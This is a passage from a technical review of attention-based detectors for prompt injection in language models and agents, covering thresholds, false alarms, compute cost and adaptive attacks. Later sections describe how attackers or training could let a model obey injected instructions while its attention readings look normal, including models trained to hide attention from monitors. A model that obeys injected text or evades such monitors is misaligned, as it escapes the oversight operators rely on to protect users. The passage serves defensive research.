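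Differences in the attacks may explain why the 0.707 falls short of Attention Tracker's strong results on overrides, even though both methods use a few heads chosen for their reaction to an injection. Qin and colleagues used short, explicit commands, all of which visibly shifted attention in the presence heads, whether or not the model obeyed. Gupta and Tembey used more varied injections, and many of the failed ones hardly shifted attention. The size of the shift can help predict whether their attacks succeed, but it is much less useful when every attack causes a large shift.

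### Why a pattern can work where a total fails

The override probe has an advantage over a simple total because it is trained on outcomes and can give each head its own weight, including a positive one. Qin and colleagues call heads with positive weights "conflict-aware", because higher attention to the instruction in those heads is associated with override. A model might, for instance, attend to its original instruction because it conflicts with the injected one, then follow the injected one anyway. If so, adding these heads to a total would hide part of the signal, since their attention rises while that of other heads falls.

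A positive weight can also have a more mundane cause. Suppose long data lowers the instruction share of heads A and B by 0.20 each, and an override lowers A's share by a further 0.10 but doesn't change B's.

| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Average | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, attack fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Short, override | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Long, attack fails | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
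| Long, override | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

No threshold on the average separates the overrides from the failed attacks, because the short override has a higher average than the long failed attack. Head A alone has the same problem, but B minus A is 0.00 for both overrides and −0.10 for both failed attacks. A trained probe would therefore give head B a positive weight because it helps cancel out the effect of length, even though head B does not react to overrides. Some of the positive weights in the override probe may arise the same way, so a positive weight does not prove that a head attends more to the instruction during an override.

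The exact formula for each head matters little. In a reading comprehension test with Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues replaced the instruction share with the sum of attention on the instruction, still computed separately for each head. The AUROC for overrides was 0.948, compared with 0.949 for the share. Using only the attention on the data also gave 0.949. So instruction attention can predict overrides well in this setting without adjusting for attention to the data, as long as the heads are kept separate and their weights are learned from known outcomes.

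### Templates, wording and length

Some of the override probe's success may come from recognising the prompt template. Qin and colleagues trained each probe on six templates together. The weakest only stated the task, while the strongest also repeated it after the data and told the model to ignore embedded instructions. On sentiment classification, with 500 attacks per template, Qwen3-8B obeyed 178, 265, 43 and 50 with the four weaker templates and none with the two strongest. A detector that only identified the template and ranked it by how often attacks on it succeed would have an AUROC of 0.85 on these 3,000 attacks, compared with 0.986 for the probe.

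The probe does learn more than this, because it also works within a single template. With the weakest template, it flagged 170 of the 178 overrides and 40 of the 322 failed attacks. With the second, it flagged 246 of 265 overrides and 21 of 235 failed attacks. It was less reliable with the third, where overrides were rare and it missed 9 of 43. For an operator who uses one fixed system prompt, the results for similar prompts are therefore a better guide than the pooled AUROC, which is probably too optimistic.

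Qin and colleagues also averaged the predicted probability of override over all attacks on each template and compared it with the actual success rate. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, the two had a rank correlation of 0.99. These averages could help a developer choose a template, but a probe that only recognised templates would also do well on this test, because every template was in its training data.

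Attack style is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the training and test attacks used the same six styles and the same list of phrases. The probe may have learned which styles tend to work on each model. The researchers trained on one style and tested on another only for the presence probe. They tested the override probe on new kinds of attack only in the adaptive tests.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the overrides and failed attacks they compare may differ in wording, length, source and type of attack. Length is a particular concern for Attention Tracker, because when Zou and colleagues ran it on clean prompts from two collections of long documents, it raised false alarms on 99 per cent of one and 98 per cent of the other. If overrides tended to be in longer texts, the detector would score them higher even if the model processed them no differently. Gupta and Tembey used the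 same outer template for every prompt, which removes differences in format, but they did not match the groups for length.

They recommend matched attacks for future work. A useful test would compare pairs of prompts with the same task, attack style and length, where a small change in the text decides whether the model obeys. Ye and colleagues came close to this design when they placed a fixed command in different surroundings, but they measured hidden states and did not record attention. Running one prompt many times and comparing the runs that end in an override with the rest would not help, because attention during prefill depends only on the prompt and is the same in every run.

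## Could attention serve as a live warning?

An operator using an attention-based detector in a running system has to decide when to read attention, what score should raise an alarm, and how to respond to one. False alarms interrupt legitimate work, and in some models the attention weights are difficult or impossible to read.

### One request through a monitored agent

In an example from *AgentWatcher*, a user asks an agent to find an electricity bill and pay it. The agent's tools return text containing an injected instruction to send money to a different account first.

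Monitoring this agent requires the software that builds the prompt to record which tokens belong to the user's request and which to the tool result. The request may be in several pieces. When a template repeats the task after the data, Qin and colleagues count both copies as instruction. In a long session, the operator also has to classify the agent's own earlier messages, which may already repeat the attacker's words.

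The model then reads the tool result. At the last token, the monitor adds up each head's attention to the request and to the tool result, and combines these sums into a score. In Qin and colleagues' system, this step takes only two weighted sums once the attention weights are available. If the presence probe detects no injection, the agent continues. Otherwise, the override probe determines whether the agent may continue. An operator could also send doubtful cases to a person or a slower check.

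| When the monitor reads attention | What the operator can still prevent |
|---|---|
| End of prefill | Any reply or action based on the tool result |
| While the model writes | The rest of the reply, and any tool call the software has not yet run |
| When the tool call is complete but has not run | The payment |
| After the payment | Another attack from the same source |

Every new tool result needs its own prefill, so the monitor can take a reading before each action. But for an agent, a reading taken after the model starts writing is often early enough, because a tool call has no effect until the software runs it. A chatbot that displays each word immediately doesn't allow that delay. By waiting, the monitor can also use the model's written reasoning, which was a good guide to whether attacks failed in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

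Blocking one action leaves the injected text in the conversation. The model can use that text again at the next step unless the operator deletes the tool result containing it or ends the session.

### A perfect ranking with a bad threshold

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured Attention Tracker's errors at a fixed threshold. They apparently ran it on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the model they name for another test of the detector. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the detector had an AUROC of 1.00 and made no errors. On MMLU-PI, a benchmark they built from multiple-choice exam questions, it again had an AUROC of 1.00 and raised no false alarms, but it missed 69 per cent of the injections.

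Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three harmless prompts have focus scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and three injected ones have 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Every injected prompt scores below every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.0. But a detector that flags scores below 0.40 misses two of the three injections. A threshold of 0.65 would catch all three without a false alarm. Attention Tracker's threshold was likewise too low for MMLU-PI, although a suitable one existed.

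A threshold can also work for one prompt template and fail on another. When Qin and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on summarisation prompts with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged an AUROC of 1.000 over six templates, but it raised false alarms on 7.2 per cent of clean prompts and missed 8.7 per cent of injections. When the ranking within a template is nearly perfect, a threshold can cause many false alarms or many misses on that template, but hardly both. The two kinds of error must therefore have come mostly from different templates.

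Probabilities can become unreliable in the same way. On Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues' presence probe still ranked prompts perfectly on attack styles it had not been trained on, but its log-loss, which rises as the probability given to the correct answer falls, was about 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 after training on all six styles. This means the probe gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 76 to 86 per cent on the unfamiliar styles, compared with 96 to 97 per cent after the full training.

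The safest remedy is to set the threshold using prompts from the system the detector will protect. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, and an operator can choose a threshold that flags, say, one in 1,000 of them. This controls false alarms, but the operator needs labelled attacks to measure how many injections the detector then misses.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90 per cent of injections and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless inputs. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 injections, of which it catches 90. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or about 4 per cent. As a formula,

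$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.02}\approx0.043$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs with an injection, $r$ the share of injections caught and $f$ the false positive rate. In a benchmark where half the inputs contain an injection, 98 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the original attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. A small test cannot confirm such a low rate. MMLU-PI has 200 harmless inputs, and a detector that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.09 per cent at the same confidence level, an operator would need to test about 3,300 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

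False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many inputs per task. With a 2 per cent false positive rate and 20 tool results, about a third of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead to unnecessary investigations and can cause operators to abandon a detector.

Running a second check on each alarm can help. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false ones. About 86 real and 40 false alarms then remain, so 68 per cent are real, but four or five more injections are missed. The second check can be slow and use a lot of compute, since it only has to examine about 2 per cent of all inputs. If both checks rely on similar signals, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the benefit will be smaller.

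### Refusing what the model would have handled

Even a correct alarm can stop a task that the model would have finished. In Qin and colleagues' sentiment test on Qwen3-8B, Attention Tracker and the presence probe rejected all 3,000 attacks, including those that the model resisted. The table compares these results with those of the two-probe system on each of the six prompt templates, using counts calculated from the published percentages. Each template keeps the features of those above it.

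| Feature added to the template | Resisted attacks, all rejected by presence-only detectors | Resisted attacks rejected by two probes | Overrides | Overrides let through by two probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task and format only) | 322 | 40 | 178 | 8 |
| Task moved to system prompt | 235 | 21 | 265 | 19 |
| Tags around the data | 457 | 42 | 43 | 9 |
| Cue for the answer | 450 | 28 | 50 | 6 |
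| Task repeated after the data | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning about embedded instructions | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all six templates, the presence-only detectors needlessly refused 2,464 inputs but let no override through. The two probes refused only 132 of those but let through 42 of the 536 overrides. They avoided about 56 needless refusals for each override they let through. That trade-off is good for a sentiment classifier but might be terrible for an agent that makes payments.

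The trade-off was less favourable on translation, a harder task. With Qwen3-32B, the two probes still rejected 22 to 38 per cent of the attacks that the model resisted, depending on the template. The overrides they let through made up 6 to 19 per cent of all attacks.

An operator who lets a resisted attack pass should still record it, because a website that contains one attempt to hijack an agent may later contain another with different wording. With a record of the first attempt, the operator can block the site.

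### The cost of reading attention

An attention monitor usually needs slower code that saves, for every head, a full map of the weight each token gives to every other token. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing these maps for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB. A classifier that read hidden states needed 2.2 GB. The monitors added only a few milliseconds to prefill, so the main overhead was memory.

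The memory needed for full attention maps grows with the square of the prompt length. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so at two bytes per weight its maps would take about 8.6 GB for 2,048 tokens and 2,200 GB for 32,768 tokens. But Attention Tracker only uses the attention weights at the last token, which would take 67 MB for the longer prompt.

Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only this last row but leave it to future work. In principle, a monitor could let the fast routine process the prompt, then recompute the last row from the final token's query and the keys, which the model already stores to generate text. This would reduce computation less for detectors that use more positions, such as Rennervate, which reads attention from 32 reply tokens, and AlignSentinel, which reads it from every token of the untrusted input.

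In hybrid models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, some layers lack full attention weights but still carry information between positions in a compressed form. An instruction could therefore influence the reply through layers that an attention monitor cannot read. A detector built for an ordinary transformer might also rely on attention heads that have no counterpart in a hybrid.

Customers of closed models cannot read those models' attention, although the companies that run them could. A customer can pass the same text through an open model and read that model's attention instead. This may help find an injected instruction, but it cannot show whether the closed model is still following the authorised one.

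### Using attention to find suspicious text

Attention can be used more modestly to pick out a few passages, which a separate step then removes or checks. The operator then doesn't have to infer from an attention score alone that the model has started following someone else's instructions.

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes suspicious text before the main model reads it. It tells a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to follow any instructions in the untrusted text. The model writes a single token, and PISanitizer records how much attention that token gives to each token of the text. An injected instruction should receive a lot of attention because the model has been told to obey it. The user's request is left out, so passages that only help to answer it should not stand out.

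PISanitizer scores each token of the text by averaging the attention over the heads in each layer and keeping the highest layer average, so that layers that barely react don't lower the score. It then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, merges nearby peaks and deletes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the main model, PISanitizer cut the success rate of one strong attack on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, from 66 to 1 per cent. The score for correct answers under attack rose from 0.24 to 0.59, the same as without an attack. On code completion, the same attack's success rate fell from 73 per cent to zero, but the quality score recovered only to 0.37, compared with 0.42 without an attack. Cleaning a context of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds.

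PISanitizer assumes that untrusted text should contain no instructions, which is reasonable for most documents that a user wants summarised. But it selects text to delete without access to the user's task, so it might also remove helpful instructions returned by an agent's tools, such as a grammar checker's advice.

*AgentWatcher* avoids this difficulty by waiting until the agent has written an action. It uses the attention from the action's tokens to select three stretches of about 210 tokens each from everything the agent has read. A second model, based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then receives these stretches with the user's task, the action and a list of rules, one of which is that instructions needed for the task are harmless. Before the action runs, the second model outputs a short reason and a verdict on whether there is an injection.

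On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, *AgentWatcher* reduced the success rate of two kinds of attack from 22 per cent to 1 per cent for one and zero for the other. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 73 to 71 per cent. The attention weights came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because GPT-4o-mini's are not available.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the judge. When the judge read the whole context without the attention step, it did about as well on AgentDojo, with the same attack success rates and 70 per cent success on ordinary tasks. The attention step helped more on some long documents. In code completion, for example, simple attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time with it and 10 per cent without it. Selecting text also carries a risk, because the judge never sees an injection outside the selected text.

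Each check took 8.2 seconds on average, so *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing passwords. In the base-rate example, checking all 100,000 inputs would take about 228 hours of computing time on one processor, while checking only the 2,088 flagged inputs would take less than five hours.

*AttnTrace* is mainly a tool for investigating an attack afterwards. Given a suspicious output, it splits the context into passages and ranks them by the attention they receive from the output's tokens. It scores each passage by its five most-attended tokens, because the attention to most other tokens is noisy.

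Attackers can also plant the same demand in several places, which divides the attention among the copies. Suppose a single injected token has nine times the softmax weight of all the ordinary text. Alone, it gets 0.90 of the attention, but if there are five copies, each gets only 0.20. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of 40 per cent of the passages and averages the results. In a selection with two of the five copies, each gets about 0.49.

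Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced both the answers and the attention weights on a question-answering dataset with contexts of about 11,000 words. On average, 99 per cent of the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest contained part of an injection, compared with 77 per cent for simple averaging of attention. An open model can also trace a closed model's output. In tests with GPT-5, removing the top five passages chosen by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced attack success from 60 per cent to zero.

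Tracing can also improve Attention Tracker by giving it less text to examine. On long contexts with a basic attack, its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95 when it examined only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. The share of successful attacks it missed fell from 64 to 21 per cent, and its false positive rate fell from 13 to 6 per cent. But this combination cannot give a warning at the end of prefill, because AttnTrace needs an output to trace. The combination also takes about 10 to 20 seconds, although running the 30 measurements in parallel would shorten this. An agent could wait that long before an important payment, but probably not before every step.

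## Can an adversary separate attention from compliance?

Most tests of attention-based detectors use attacks that were not designed to evade them. A motivated attacker would look for text that makes the model obey while the attention readings stay normal, and the transformer architecture doesn't rule out such text. A focus score reduces attention in a few heads to one number, but the reply depends on every head, the value vectors and any relays through other tokens. Many internal states therefore share the same normal score, and some of them may lead to an override. Whether an attacker can produce such a state depends on what they control.

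| Party | What it can change | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants text | The wording of an email, web page or other data | How the model reacts to text and, for deliberate evasion, how the detector's score reacts |
| A developer or supplier who controls training | All the model's parameters, including those that compute attention | Roughly which attention weights the operator will measure |
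| A training process that rewards low alarm scores | The same parameters | Nothing, because the score itself steers the training |

The outsider has the hardest task. The same fixed model computes both the attention and the reply from the same text, so the outsider cannot adjust one head in isolation. But if the model has open weights, they can run their own copy and reproduce the focus score, because the method for selecting heads is public. With a closed model, they may learn only whether an attack worked.

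### Training a model to hide its attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, took the position of a dishonest supplier. They trained classifiers with a penalty for attending to certain words, on tasks where they could check whether the models still used those words:

- Deciding whether a biography describes a physician or a surgeon. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made words such as "she" a useful clue.
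- Identifying the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography, where the pronouns alone determined the correct label.
- Judging the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Here the penalty covered the whole review.
- Predicting from a reference letter whether a graduate school accepted the applicant. The penalty covered the applicant's rank and percentile at the end of the letter.

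The table gives results for BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads. Each attention figure is the most attention that any one head gave to the penalised words. All values are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention, normal training | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | below 0.001 |
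| Gender | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | below 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | below 0.001 |
| Reference letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | below 0.01 |

The gender and sentiment tasks give the clearest evidence. Without the pronouns, BERT could identify gender only 72.8 per cent of the time, so a model that scores 99.8 per cent must be using them, regardless of its attention weights. The occupation task gives weaker evidence because removing the relevant words lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points.

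Pruthi and colleagues traced two workarounds in simpler models. In a BiLSTM, information about the pronouns had spread to neighbouring words, so the model still identified gender correctly over 99 per cent of the time with its attention to the pronouns set at zero. In a model without a recurrent network, the pronouns' vectors grew longer, which made up for their tiny attention weights. In other tasks, models that differed only in their random starting values learned different workarounds, so an auditor who finds one cannot assume that the next model uses it too.

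Hiding attention sometimes reduced performance. The BiLSTM's accuracy on film reviews fell from 76.9 to 61.0 per cent. In English-to-German translation, cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, only from 24.4 to 23.7. Cutting it to 1.1 per cent lowered the score to 20.6.

The altered heat maps also misled people. Three graduate students each looked at 50 occupation predictions from a normally trained BiLSTM and 50 from a penalised one. They thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the normal model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on it. They rated the penalised model's highlighting almost as trustworthy as the normal model's (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The adversarial attention that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained scored only 1.00, because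 it usually put all its weight on a single uninformative word. Three people are a small sample, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

These were small models with one narrow task each, and the researchers knew in advance which words to penalise. A supplier of a chat model would have to suppress attention to injected instructions whose wording it doesn't know in advance. This may harm the model's performance, because the model still has to attend to documents to summarise them.

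The experiments show the kind of separation that would defeat a monitor. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the authorised instruction, 0.35 to an injected one and 0.05 to the rest of the data. The authorised instruction's share of the attention on these three is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If training cuts attention to the injected text to 0.01 and moves the other 0.34 to the start marker, that share rises to 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. The injected text could still contribute as much as before if its value vectors became 35 times as long, or if other heads carried the same content. Current models have many more heads and layers than BERT, so this could happen in more ways, but that does not prove that training would produce this effect.

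Selecting heads separately for each model partly protects the operator. If training has removed the attention shift altogether, the selection procedure will find no suitable heads, and the operator will notice. But the operator will not notice if the shift is missing only on inputs they did not try. Pruthi and colleagues point out that any insight from attention depends on knowing what a model was trained to do, and operators who download a model rarely know this in full.

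### Training that hides attention by accident

A developer can produce the same result without meaning to. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks override version A of a model, and the monitor catches 90 of those 100. Version B is also overridden 100 times, but the monitor catches only 30. A developer who keeps the version with fewer alarms will choose B, which obeys attackers just as often and is harder to monitor.

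The same can happen during training if an alarm lowers the model's reward. The model can trigger fewer alarms either by no longer following injected instructions or by following them without the usual shift in attention, and the alarm score does not distinguish between the two. Pruthi and colleagues used a deliberate penalty, so they did not directly test whether this happens by accident, but BERT lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on any of their tasks. Training may therefore easily produce a model that follows injected instructions without the usual shift in attention.

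The simplest precaution is to keep the detector's alarms out of both training and model selection, and to count overrides by reading the outputs. A developer who trains on one detector's alarms can hold out a second detector as a check, although the hidden shift may affect both.

### What text alone has achieved

Jia and colleagues found that Attention Tracker, running on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, missed 66 to 100 per cent of injections in adaptive tests. In the hardest adaptive test of BASIS, by Qin and colleagues, detection of overrides on Qwen3-8B fell from 94.0 to 73.3 per cent. Geng and colleagues report attack success rates of 0 to 4 per cent against PISanitizer in six adaptive tests.

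The Attention Tracker result is the clearest evidence that text alone can separate attention from compliance. In the tests that produced the 66 per cent figure, every injection that evaded the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. The tests used only 50 cases from Open-Prompt-Injection and 25 from MMLU-PI. On MMLU-PI, the detector's threshold was badly set even for ordinary attacks. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the detector had caught every ordinary attack, so a poor threshold does not explain the failure there.

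The attacker gained more in the BASIS test than the fall in the detection rate suggests. Among 500 ordinary attacks, 50 overrode the model's instructions and the system missed three, so 0.6 per cent of all attacks succeeded. Among the 50 adaptive attacks, 45 were overrides and the system missed 12, so 24 per cent succeeded. With only 45 overrides, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 59 to 84 per cent. All of these results come from one model, one task and one prompt template. The system blocked all 49 or 50 overrides in each of the three other adaptive tests.

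PISanitizer deletes the text that draws the most attention from a model told to obey any instructions. Geng and colleagues argue that this presents attackers with a dilemma, because a more compelling injection is also easier to find. Without the defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 35 to 82 per cent of the time.

The dilemma is plausible, but an attacker may be able to escape it because its two conditions apply to different prompts. The injected text must work alongside the user's task, but attract little attention under PISanitizer's own instruction. Geng and colleagues found it hard to search for text that met both conditions, but that does not prove that no such text exists. Their result is also weak evidence about instruction attention, which PISanitizer does not measure.

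Ranking the three defences by these numbers is risky because the models, tasks and search effort differed. It may also matter that Jia and colleagues tested someone else's detector, while the other two groups tested their own.

### Must a successful injection break the attention graph?

*Spectral Guardrails*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, claims in its abstract that a successful injection must, for mathematical reasons, collapse the "algebraic connectivity" of the attention graph. If true, this would restrict any attacker.

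In an attention graph, each token is a node, and the link between two tokens is as strong as the attention between them, regardless of which one attends to the other. If $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each token's total, the algebraic connectivity $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $D-W$. It is zero when the graph falls into separate pieces. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which uses such measures to detect errors in tool calls, gives the Cheeger inequality, half of which is

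$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\le h$$

To find $h$, one splits the tokens into two groups, adds up the strengths of the links between them and divides by the number of tokens in the smaller group. The lowest result over all splits is $h$. Suppose two instruction tokens and two data tokens have four links between them, each with strength 0.1. This split gives 0.4/2 = 0.2, so $\lambda_2$ is at most twice that, or 0.4. If the links weaken to 0.01, $\lambda_2$ is at most 0.04. An injection that divides the prompt into two groups with little attention between them must therefore lower connectivity.

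But a model can follow an injected instruction without such a split. Suppose a graph has one node each for the authorised instruction, the injected instruction and the reply. The reply's link to the authorised instruction is 0.8, its link to the injected one is 0.2, and the link between the two instructions is 0.1. The connectivity is 0.44. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.2 makes the reply draw mainly on the injected instruction, but the connectivity stays at 0.44 because the graph is the same except that two labels have changed places. Instruction attention falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

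A proof that every successful injection collapses the graph therefore needs an assumption that excludes this case, such as that a working injection is cut off from the rest of the prompt. It also needs the assumption that influence follows attention weight, because the graph leaves out the value vectors. An attacker can look for text that violates either assumption, so the theorem would apply only to attacks that satisfy both.

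The reported detection results are good but do not settle whether an adversary can separate attention from compliance. Across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, a classifier trained on several graph measures had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. On the benchmark with the fewest telltale words, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a simple method based on word frequencies. If connectivity had collapsed in every attack and in no harmless prompt, connectivity alone would have scored 1.0. Failed attacks in the data could explain some of the shortfall.

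Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove a related limit. A family of spectral measures gives the same value for an attention pattern and its reverse, so these measures cannot show which way information flows. This matters less in a chat model, where the causal mask already fixes the direction. Their experiments on hallucination (false or unsupported statements by a model) are more worrying for a fixed alarm rule, because hallucinations went with bottlenecks in the attention graph on one benchmark and with overly diffuse attention on another. Controlling for text length also lowered the AUROC by up to 0.28.

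### What a defender can do

Monitoring many heads instead of one total does not force an attacker to keep every reading normal if a learned probe combines the heads into a single score, because the attacker only has to change that score. The only adaptive attack that succeeded against BASIS targeted the override probe, although that probe uses far more heads than the presence probe. An operator could set a separate alarm on each head, but false alarms would add up. With 100 heads and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent for each, nearly 10 per cent of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent. Separate alarms would not expose a dishonest supplier either, since the penalty on BERT suppressed attention even in the head that attended most to the chosen words.

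Gupta and Tembey's results give a better reason to combine attention with a hidden-state probe, because Attention Tracker and PIShield were strongest on different attacks. If two detectors each missed 20 per cent of overrides independently, only 4 per cent would evade both, though there would be more false alarms. An attacker who can test text against both detectors would look for text that evades both, so the detectors' misses would no longer be independent. Gupta and Tembey also cite Fomin (2026), where hidden-state probes learned to recognise which dataset an example came from and performed substantially worse on datasets left out of their training. An outsider can easily change the style of a text without changing the instructions it contains.

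Causal checks test behaviour rather than attention weights. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a defence by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that reruns each step of an agent with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the request evidently did not cause it, and MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. Keeping attention readings normal does not help an attacker evade this check. MELON has provable guarantees under certain conditions, but it doubles the computation needed to run the model. It could also raise false alarms when the data makes the next step obvious, as when an agent opens an overdue bill and would pay it whether or not the user asked. And it could miss an injected action that occurs only when the user's request is present.

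Running this check only after an attention alarm would avoid most of its overhead, but an attack that evades the alarm would also evade the check. For payments and other irreversible actions, running it every time makes more sense.

Another kind of rerun makes small random changes to the text and takes a majority vote over the results. Kawasaki and Lee describe SmoothLLM, which uses this method against jailbreaks and needs 10 to 50 runs per query. It may disrupt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but the two suspect that injections written in ordinary language would survive better.

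An operator can keep the learned weights and the threshold private, which gives some protection against outsiders. The BASIS results give a rough idea of how much, since the attacker who reduced detection to 73.3 per cent could see the probes' scores. But an attacker who can keep trying may not need the scores. If a detector catches 94 per cent of overrides, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each of which would override an unprotected model, has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through. At 73.3 per cent detection, the chance is 96 per cent. Blocking a source after its first alarm is therefore probably as useful as keeping the detector secret. Secrecy offers little protection against a supplier who has suppressed the attention shift in every head.

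Jia and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should first make a serious effort to defeat it. They cite research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, where many defences failed soon after publication because their designers had tested them too weakly. Before relying on an attention monitor, an operator should ask for evidence of a serious attempt to defeat it, preferably by testers who did not build it, and should repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt template changes. A detector that catches all 50 adaptive attacks in a test could still miss up to about 6 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also does not cover attacks that a more determined search would have found.
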